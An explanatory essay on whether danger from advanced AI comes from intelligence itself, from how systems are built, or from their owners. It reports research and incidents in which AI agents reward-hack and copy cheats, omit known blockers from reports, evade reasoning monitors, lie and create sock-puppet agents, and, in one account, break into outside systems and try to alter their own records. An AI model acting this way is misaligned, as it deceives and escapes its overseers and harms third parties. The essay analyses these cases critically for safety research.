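A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first train it to predict text. If the model gives "Paris" a 60% chance of coming after "The capital of France is", the training program adjusts the weights to raise that chance slightly. After this stage, known as pre-training, the model can continue almost any kind of writing, from legal contracts to conspiracy theories. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* that a model at this stage is not yet an optimiser. It can imitate people who pursue goals, but developers still have to train it to pursue goals itself.

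In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of examples that show how they want it to behave. They also ask people to compare answers, and train the model to give the kind people prefer.

Reinforcement learning on scored tasks teaches a model to get results. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as fixing a bug, and a program checks each one. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the successful attempts. Developers use this method to train models to reason at length and work as agents.

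A simple calculation shows how scoring can teach a model to cheat. Suppose an honest solution passes the check 40% of the time, a cheat always passes, and the model starts out cheating in 5% of its attempts. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it passes, the odds of cheating grow by a factor of 2.5 per round. After five rounds, the model cheats 84% of the time. If the problems are harder and an honest solution passes only 10% of the time, the model reaches that level in two rounds. Real training is more complicated, but it also tends to reward whatever passes.

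Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a passing score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. Misspecified objectives usually take this form in practice.

### Changing the training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security holes. When the researchers then asked the model a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, about a fifth of its answers were alarming. For example, it praised Nazis and recommended that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

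Betley's group also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests in which users said they needed it for a computer security class. That model behaved normally on other tasks. Both models had learned to write the same insecure code, so the difference must have come from what the examples implied about the assistant writing it. A plausible explanation is that pre-training leaves a model able to play many characters, and the original examples pushed it towards a malicious one.

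*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the change in behaviour as broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted how it would score on a question afterwards. So the effect depends on what the model learned earlier as well as on the new examples.

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples didn't make GPT-4o more intelligent, so this is evidence that an unwanted disposition can come solely from how a model is trained. It also suggests that a model's dispositions are hard to choose precisely, because training in one bad habit produced several others. However, the study mostly measured what the model wrote in conversation, and a model that praises dictators in a chat may not act accordingly.

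*What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, treats the finding as mildly good news because, if bad behaviours occur together, training a model to be good in one respect may make it better in others.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop and test training methods to reduce ten behavioural failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. Each agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed a method, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel and could see one another's results.

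A separate program scored each trained model on three to five tests of the failure. On each test it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Each test measures how much of the gap between the model's score before training and a perfect score of 1 the method closes. If a model goes from 0.4 to 0.7, the method has closed half the gap. The program combined the results with a geometric mean, which for two tests is the square root of the product of the two results. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on the other gets 30%, instead of the ordinary average of 50%, and a method that makes no progress on one of the tests gets zero. This made it hard to succeed by improving on just one test.

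The leading methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests that the agents never saw, and also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, also spent up to eight hours each on an idea. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven failures that the humans worked on. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of repeated trial and error than for superior judgement.

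The study's check on ability is its most useful part for judging whether danger is inherent. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that left the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Ten times, they found a change in training that removed a fault and left ability intact, which is what the construction-specific claim predicts. The check could have missed a small loss or a loss in some other area.

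The target models had only about two to seven billion weights, far fewer than the leading models are thought to have. In an early trial on a stronger system, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on simulated audits of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap is important because a model is most likely to learn to cheat when it is trained on scored tasks.

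All ten failures also had tests to begin with. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to judge. Automated researchers could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, and developers would then be wrongly confident that a model was safe. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

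### Changing only the surroundings

A model's behaviour can change a great deal without any change to its weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The agents had instructions not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by failing the test or reporting it, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

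In the first of 17 experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams, where each could open a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Both groups used the same model and had the same rule against cheating.

Vaid found evidence that an accepted cheat both acts as permission and shows other agents how to cheat. Showing lone agents a working cheat, with no hint of where it came from, raised the number who cheated from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. When Vaid added a line to the team file stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%, although agents could still see the code. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat went on to cheat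 themselves.

Three OpenAI models reacted to accepted cheats to different degrees:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks that differences in alignment training may partly explain this, which would support the construction-specific view. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. The sample is also small. If the 84 cases were independent, a model that cheated 2% of the time would still have an 18% chance of not cheating in any of them.

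In another experiment, Vaid connected 256 agents in a network and planted one that always cheated. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, none of it marked as accepted. Across 12 such networks, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12%.

The experiments are strong evidence that safety-testing a model on its own can miss how it will behave among other agents. They support the construction-specific reading, because construction includes deployment, and Vaid greatly changed the amount of cheating by changing what agents could see of each other's work. Although the experiments involved 20,111 agents, their scope was narrow. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, about four fifths of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of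 the experiments. The cheating also didn't always last, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

### Changing the size of the model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied whether more capable models have more consistent preferences. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models again and again which of two outcomes they would prefer, and fitted a value to each outcome with this formula:

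P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

- P(x over y) is the probability that the model picks outcome x.
- μ (mu) is the average value that the model puts on an outcome.
- σ² (sigma squared) measures how much that value varies from one question to the next.
- Φ (phi) converts the result into a probability, which is 50% when the two outcomes have the same average value.

If x has an average value of 1, y has an average value of 0, and both have a variance of 1, the model should pick x about 76% of the time. A model's preferences are coherent when one set of values predicts nearly all of its choices. The values fitted better for more capable models, and circular preferences, like the ones for apples, bananas and cherries, were rarer. Random choices would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, compared with below 1% for the largest models.

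This looks like evidence for the inherent view, because something like a system of goals seems to appear as models improve. Some of the details fit instrumental convergence too. More capable models were less willing to have their values changed, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect. But they were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion, and their interest in other kinds of power did not change with capability. Instrumental convergence gives no reason to expect either result.

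Choosing A over B in a questionnaire also doesn't show that a model would pursue A. A model that understands the options better will answer more consistently even if it has no goals of its own, just as someone who knows a novel well can give consistent answers about what its hero would prefer. When Mazeika and colleagues asked some open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time, but these were still written answers rather than actions.

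The comparison doesn't isolate capability, either. The 23 models came from different developers, who trained them differently, and the more capable ones probably had more training of every kind. Capable models also had similar values, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers pre-train them on much the same text. The researchers also changed one model's values by retraining it to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its political bias fell, including in situations that the training had not covered.

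Stable preferences would matter more if models pursued them steadily. Hägele and colleagues investigated whether models fail in consistent ways, as a system with the wrong goal would, or at random. They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose two kitchen scales weigh a 100-gram weight. One always reads 110 grams, and the other reads 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first scale's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so it is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second.

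The researchers gave models science questions, general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually repeating each at least 30 times. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. This held even between long and short attempts at the same question, so it wasn't only because hard questions take longer. In Qwen3, a family of open models, larger versions were more consistent in their mistakes on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones.

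Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, greater intelligence doesn't automatically produce the single-minded agent in the standard argument, though such accidents can still kill people.

Error-incoherence can give the wrong impression because it is the ratio of variance to total error (squared bias plus variance). Suppose a weak model has a squared bias of 12 and a variance of 8, and a strong one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4. Error-incoherence doubles from 40% to 80%, even though the strong model's answers have half the variance. This happens because squared bias, which measures consistent mistakes, falls by a larger proportion than variance does.

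Random errors are also easier to remove. Averaging several attempts at a question leaves the bias unchanged and divides the variance by the number of attempts. With a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 6, averaging six attempts cuts error-incoherence from 60% to 20%. An agent in the real world often can't repeat an action, but it can check its work and correct mistakes. Hägele and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer agents finish much longer tasks, which suggests that developers have found ways to keep errors from accumulating.

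The tasks also had clear right answers, which left little room for a misspecified objective. Hägele and colleagues worry that if the objective is badly chosen, greater capability would remove other errors but leave the bias from the objective, so a very capable model would reliably do the wrong thing. Their results are therefore reassuring about goals that appear by accident, but not about flaws in what developers reward.

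### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of much stronger models, based partly on an incident involving another AI company, Hugging Face. The test checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, although it was much more capable.

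This figure should have risen if misbehaviour simply increased with capability. But OpenAI had changed pre-training, reinforcement learning and its alignment work at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which change helped. A company that designs a test in response to an embarrassing incident also has a strong reason to train its next model not to repeat it. The zero is evidence that developers can fix a known problem, which is weaker than evidence that the model will respect limits in general.

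OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for two models released in November, gives a less encouraging comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on a task, a failure called "blocker deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in its coding product greatly reduce these omissions, so this fault also depends partly on how people deploy the model.

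GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at avoiding detection by monitors that read its reasoning. These results best support the inherent view of any in OpenAI's comparison, because the more capable model was harder to oversee. But the two models also differ in their training, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that varies only capability or only training.

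In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on new models, objects to treating similar scores as reassuring. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so equal scores would mean that developers are losing ground. For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, it will misbehave in 5% of all tests. A successor that recognises 80% will misbehave in only 2%, and will look safer even though it behaves the same in real use. Nobody knows whether this happened with Astra, but a model that can often recognise a test behaves at best as well in real use as its scores indicate.

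### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and people can no longer stop them. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

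*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and his host, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, were concerned because developers reward AI for scoring well on tasks, not for actually helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software site to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent lied and created a second agent that posed as a user and supported its request.

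MIRI predicted behaviour like this when it argued that a system trained to get past obstacles may treat people as obstacles. But one case can't show how common such behaviour is, and the three-year forecast is Christiano's judgement, not an experimental result.

The mechanism Christiano describes depends on what developers reward, so it is specific to how a system is built. But developers can't easily stop training on scored tasks, because these are a large part of how they make models more capable. They could try to improve the scoring. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. On this view, the fault comes from the training and gets harder to fix as models become more capable.

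Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression of a new product, but it is what we would expect from Christiano's explanation.

### Why no experiment separates training from capability

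To separate the effects of training and capability, researchers would have to try several training methods at several levels of capability. Suppose they found these rates of misbehaviour:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10% | 30% |
| Method B | 5% | 5% |

The stronger model is worse under method A but not under method B, so the effect of capability would depend on the method. If the rate under method B had also risen, say to 25%, capability would seem to worsen the problem under both methods. Someone who believes the danger is inherent should expect rates to rise under almost every method that produces a goal-directed system, once the models are capable enough.

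Chen and colleagues came closest to filling in such a table, because they tested both the original and the retrained versions of smaller and larger models. But the larger models were at most a few times the size of the smaller ones, and none was close to superintelligent. Vaid kept the weights fixed, which is the most direct way to rule out a change in the model, but did not compare versions of one model that differed only in capability. Mazeika's and Hägele's groups covered a wider range of capability, but most of their models also differed in training.

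Part of the difficulty is that a model's capability comes from its training. Another thousand hours of reinforcement learning may make a model better at programming and also give it more practice at fooling the grader. Researchers can't add the skill and leave out the experience that produced it. They could compare two methods that produce equal skill, but for the strongest models this would require at least one extra training run, probably at great expense, and the result would have little commercial use.

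### Whether weak models are a guide

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their companion site that good behaviour in today's models matters little for superintelligence, partly because whatever a model has learned to treat as "good" is probably only a rough match for the real thing. It might put too much weight on social approval, for example. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* cites an older model that refused to explain how to gut a fish because it classed this as unethical. A rough match may be good enough for a chatbot, but not for a superintelligence that pursued it as far as it could.

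The other reason is that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. A language model can switch between characters, and Betley's experiment showed that slight retraining can make it profess good or bad values. ChatGPT will say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage them. The authors think the collection of drives that selects the character is what matters, and that nobody knows how to make one particular concept control those drives as the system becomes smarter and its circumstances change.

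It is reasonable to object that a polite chatbot doesn't show the problem is solved, because good behaviour in weak models is poor evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. But by the same reasoning, their bad behaviour should be poor evidence too. A model that copies a teammate's cheat on a programming exercise may just be doing what others do, and nothing in Vaid's results suggests that it has plans of its own.

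One serious failure is enough to show that a design is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires ruling out every serious way it could fail. Bad behaviour in a weak model is therefore a useful warning about a training method, even if it can't show how a superintelligence would behave. Good behaviour is useful evidence when there is an explanation of why it should last.

Trends are better evidence than the behaviour of any single model. If one training method kept working over several generations of increasingly capable models, including when they couldn't tell a test from real use, it would be harder to insist that the next generation would be different. MIRI could still reply that a model strong enough to defeat humanity would have an option that no earlier model had. Bostrom's hypothetical pi-calculating agent, for example, cooperates perfectly until it no longer needs people.

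## Danger from systems that do what they are told

Suppose developers find a way to build a superintelligence that always does what its operator wants, has no plans of its own, and lets people switch it off. It could still design a pathogen or help overthrow a government if its operator wanted that.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that machine rebellion is a less fundamental problem than how much power advanced AI confers and how much easier it makes dangerous technologies to develop, whether people or machines use that power. He thinks the usual focus on rebellion has misled many sceptics, who find it implausible and conclude that there is nothing to fear.

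In an earlier essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen imagines an entirely obedient system working for Vladimir Putin or for Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. By the mid-1990s Aum had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training. The police found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that AI will give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

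### Power without machine goals

Nielsen starts from the fact that useful and dangerous knowledge are hard to separate. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. An AI that greatly speeds up science will make more discoveries of both kinds. One might be what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that could kill most of humanity and that a small group could make cheaply and easily.

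Nobody knows of such a recipe. One candidate is a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. Another is mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, so immune systems might not recognise them. Several scientists who had been working towards mirror life publicly gave it up in 2024 because of this danger.

Nielsen argues that even if an aligned AI refuses to help a doomsday cult, as today's chatbots are trained to do, other people will build systems that don't. Armies and open-source developers will disagree with AI companies about which knowledge is too dangerous to share. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

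In Sotos's formula, the median lifetime of civilisation depends on how many people are able to end it. Sotos counted a superintelligence as one more dangerous actor, but if Nielsen is right, an obedient one would increase the number of people with that ability. If AI raised the number from Sotos's 3,000 to 300,000, the median would fall from 231 years to 2.3, even if people were no more malicious and every machine obeyed. The numbers are invented, and better defences would lower each person's chance of success.

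This again suggests that intelligence is dangerous in itself, without assuming anything about machines' goals. Even Bengio's Scientist AI, which has no goals, could be dangerous if anyone could ask it anything and its safeguards failed. A system that understands biology better than any human will also understand better how to cause harm, and its designers can't remove that knowledge without making it worse at biology. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 of technological power that "its danger is intrinsic".

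Nielsen accepts that this is a worry about science in general. He singles out AI because it could make discoveries in a few years that might otherwise have taken centuries. His argument also depends on whether a recipe for ruin exists, which is a fact about nature that no AI developer can change. Nielsen thinks one probably exists. He describes debating this at length by email with an acquaintance who thinks it extremely unlikely, but neither could prove his case.

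A milder example of knowledge that serves both sides came in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, although HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

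HAWK was not yet in use, so nobody was harmed, and its designers withdrew it. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a post for the security company Entrust, Wetmore (2026) calls this good news because the review process worked. But if a criminal had used the same ability to be the first to find a serious flaw in a system that banks already used, the result would have been much worse. Anthropic says researchers still need to decide what to do if a model breaks a system that people rely on.

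### Access, defences and institutions

One could reply to Nielsen, based on the case of HAWK, that the outcome depends on who has the ability, what defences exist and how well institutions respond. He considers this the best reply and gives a version of it himself. Governments could control the equipment for making DNA, screen orders for dangerous sequences and use the police and intelligence services, all with help from AI. People have usually dealt with new technologies this way, by solving problems as they appear.

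Nielsen agrees that this works most of the time, but doubts that it will work if the danger arrives suddenly. Even experts can be unprepared for a big enough advance. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Defence is also not guaranteed to be as easy as attack.

The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs between fields. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Hinton, Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, suggests that defenders might keep pace in computer security, where AI can speed up both sides. Defending is harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give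 it to each recipient. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows about 33,000-fold in two months, so designing a vaccine in an hour doesn't help much if manufacturing it takes that long.

Nielsen compares AI safety to fire safety. Nobody can make a match that is safe everywhere, so people also need building codes, alarms and fire brigades. In 2014, Americans spent about $273 billion on protection against fire and still lost $55 billion to it. He concludes that safety is a property of a system in a particular environment, so nobody can make a superintelligence safe by working on the superintelligence alone.

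The comparison also supports the other side, because it shows that a society can live with a cheap and destructive technology if it spends enough on defence. The order of events matters too, since a pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune. Nielsen reserves the term "dominant" for recipes that are extremely hard to defend against in any environment. If one exists and AI would make it widely available, keeping the technology from spreading may be the only protection. Otherwise, the danger depends on choices people make outside the AI system.

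Nielsen argues, controversially, that people who want to reduce the risk from AI should usually work on governance and defences rather than alignment. He thinks companies will pay for alignment research themselves because it helps sell their products. Training on human ratings made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and its success helped to start the race to build more powerful AI. The same techniques can make a system obey an army or a criminal.

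Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the same institute, objected that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, its alignment matters enormously. Nielsen agrees that alignment is necessary but says it will rarely be the part that people neglect. This claim is doubtful if Christiano is right that no current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. Companies will pay for alignment that customers notice, which may not be the kind that prevents a takeover.

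### The values of the owners

An obedient machine gets its aims from whoever controls it, so we may need to worry about its owners' aims. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that a machine could be so clever and never consider whether what it was doing was a good idea, but then realised that corporations already behave this way.

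The people who run a corporation can ask that question, but Chiang argues that capitalism doesn't reward them for asking it. He writes that when Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". He was far more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a machine waking up, and suggested that fears of superintelligence reveal more about technologists than about any real threat.

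Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, accepts much of the comparison in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agrees, for example, that Facebook's employees know people value offline friendships but the company has little incentive to act on this. But he objects to the conclusion, arguing that a fusion power plant would resemble a star and this doesn't show that nobody will ever build one. He also points out that Bostrom, in Oxford, and Yudkowsky raised the fear before Silicon Valley billionaires took it up.

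Alexander is right that the resemblance doesn't make the threat unreal. But some of his readers replied that Chiang was mainly writing about capitalism, and one argued that a very powerful AI will most likely be built by companies that want to make money, so their aims could become the machine's. If so, Chiang's essay identifies one way a superintelligence could get a bad goal even if its makers controlled it perfectly.

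James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that the companies building superintelligence gain when people call it inevitable. If it is coming anyway, the only remaining question is who should build it, and a company that claims to be the responsible choice can raise vast sums and resist ordinary regulation. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman soon returned, and most of the directors who had tried to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan takes this as evidence that profit takes priority over the stated aim of saving humanity when the two conflict.

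He also thinks the talk distracts from harm that AI is already doing. In Amazon's warehouses, software directs workers' movements and monitors their breaks. The danger here comes from obedience, because the software is doing what its owner wants. The people it harms have little say in how it works. O'Sullivan suggests citizens' assemblies with real authority over how governments use AI, and public or cooperative ownership of important computing resources.

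O'Sullivan's account of who benefits doesn't show that the warnings are false. Nielsen points out that some of the people giving them, including Hinton and Christiano, have passed up large fortunes to do so, and considers self-interest too easy an explanation for either side's views. O'Sullivan is more convincing about inevitability, because companies and governments decide what to fund and could decide differently.

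### A benign owner and a tyrant

A perfectly obedient superintelligence is more dangerous if it belongs to a tyrant than if it belongs to someone who wants to cure diseases and respects other people's rights. This is true even if the two owners have identical copies, with the same software and the same capability c. The danger is therefore construction-specific, since the construction k includes ownership.

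The tyrant would also be more secure than any in the past. Even Stalin depended on security forces who might have refused his orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, warns that a dictator would no longer need such people if obedient AI performed the key functions of the state. Automated armies could make coups easier for the same reason.

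Human disobedience has been a safeguard in democracies too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control of nuclear weapons was necessary to avoid a world war, and asks whether military AI could allow for the same kind of disobedience. It suggests that each country might want its enemies to keep humans in charge of their weapons, which makes sense if those humans might refuse a terrible order.

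A benign owner doesn't guarantee safety, because he could change his mind, die or lose control of the system to a thief. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system with static alignment shares the goals its owner has now, while one with dynamic alignment keeps matching the owner's goals as they change. If the owner becomes a tyrant, the dynamically aligned system will serve the tyranny. The statically aligned one might not, but it would also fail to follow an owner who had changed his mind for good reasons.

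They doubt that any human can be trusted with so much power. One solution in principle is to align the system with everyone whose interests matter morally. But people want incompatible things, and somebody has to decide how the system should weigh them. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) similarly argues that literal obedience can be unsafe when human preferences conflict or are incomplete.

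It may not even be clear who the owner is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that someone could build an AI to be secretly loyal to one person or a small group. The AI would appear to respect the law while working for them. Its goal would be hidden from everyone else, but it would be the goal its builders intended.

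A small advantage could also become a large one. If two economies both double every ten years and one is a year ahead, the leader always stays about 7% larger. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this changes if growth itself keeps speeding up. Suppose the leader's economy has size 10/(10 − t) in year t, and the other follows the same path a year later, with size 10/(11 − t). The leader starts 10% larger, but is 20% larger after five years and twice as large after nine. (The formula gives an infinite economy in year ten, so real growth would have to slow down before then.)

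Concentrated power doesn't have to end in catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts it will must explain how that power becomes harmful and why nothing corrects it. Wide access to AI isn't automatically safe either. The danger that someone could learn how to cause mass destruction is a reason to let very few people use the most powerful systems, while the danger of tyranny is a reason to let many people use them. Chan and colleagues think that the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power, but it could also give more people access to a dangerous biological tool.

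### The race between states

Even well-meaning owners may feel forced to take risks if they fear one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers in a race between the United States and China: that a country loses the race, that the race starts a war, or that humanity loses control of the AI.

Suppose a government values winning at 1, sharing the benefits at 0.8, losing at 0.3 and catastrophe at 0. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if neither country races, 10% if one does and 20% if both do. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The expected values for this government are:

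| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Race | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but if both race, each gets 0.52 instead of the 0.76 it would get if both held back. This result depends on how bad it is to lose. If losing were worth 0.9, perhaps because the rival would use its power decently, a government whose rival was racing would get 0.81 by holding back and 0.76 by racing. So the values a country would act on if it won affect the danger before anyone has won, because they change whether its rival is better off racing.

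War is possible even if two rival countries' systems are perfectly obedient. A government might attack its rival's data centres if it expected that rival to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, since both countries have nuclear weapons and many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But fears about shifting power have helped cause wars before, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the most advanced chips, is already a source of tension.

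They also doubt that China is currently racing to build superintelligence, at least judging by its public behaviour. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American companies and commentators have largely created the story of such a race. The United States has allowed some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, which would be odd if it were determined to win at any cost. However, the story will become true if it persuades China to start racing.

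Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a lead in AI and then give up some of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. They add that he assumed the United States would see safety rules as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI and shown little concern for alignment.

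### When nobody is in control

Better owners would solve much of this, but they would not help if they could not control the system. Chan and colleagues describe about 1,200 agents inside OpenAI that were supposed to complete computer-security tests separately. Against OpenAI's wishes, the agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to alter the records of what they had done.

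It is fair to blame OpenAI for how it trained and contained the agents, and commercial pressure may have made it less careful. But a charity or a democratic government that used the same methods could have had the same problem, because those methods would not have given the agents its good intentions. Chiang's and O'Sullivan's arguments explain why someone might choose a harmful goal or take too many risks, but they don't explain how to make a system pursue the goal its owner chose.

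Making a superintelligence more obedient can lower the risk that it seizes power while raising the risk that a person uses it to do so, because a tyrant can't carry out a long plan with a system that ignores instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment techniques involve this trade-off, though they don't consider it unavoidable. A system could be aligned so that it neither seizes power nor helps anyone else seize it.

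## What builders should be asked to justify

A company that wants to build a superintelligence owes the public a justification, and what it has to justify depends on where the danger comes from. If high intelligence is dangerous under almost any design, assurances about training and oversight hardly matter, and the company has to justify building the system at all. If the danger depends on how the system is built, the company has to justify the objective it chose, how it trained the system, how much the system may do unsupervised, and where people will use it. If the danger comes from the system's owners, the company has to say whom the system serves and who can overrule them.

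One person can make several of these demands. For example, someone who believes a safe design exists, but that nobody yet knows how to find it, has good reason to oppose building anything until a company can defend a particular design.

### Who has to prove what

Who bears the burden of proof determines whether a project goes ahead while people are still unsure if it is safe. If builders bear it, the project waits until they have shown that it is safe enough, whereas if critics bear it, the project goes ahead until they have shown that it isn't.

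The case for putting the burden of justification on builders is that they know most about the system and stand to gain most from it, while everyone else shares the risk without having agreed to it. Some dangerous industries already work this way. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain required offshore operators to submit a safety case and have the regulator accept it before they could run a platform.

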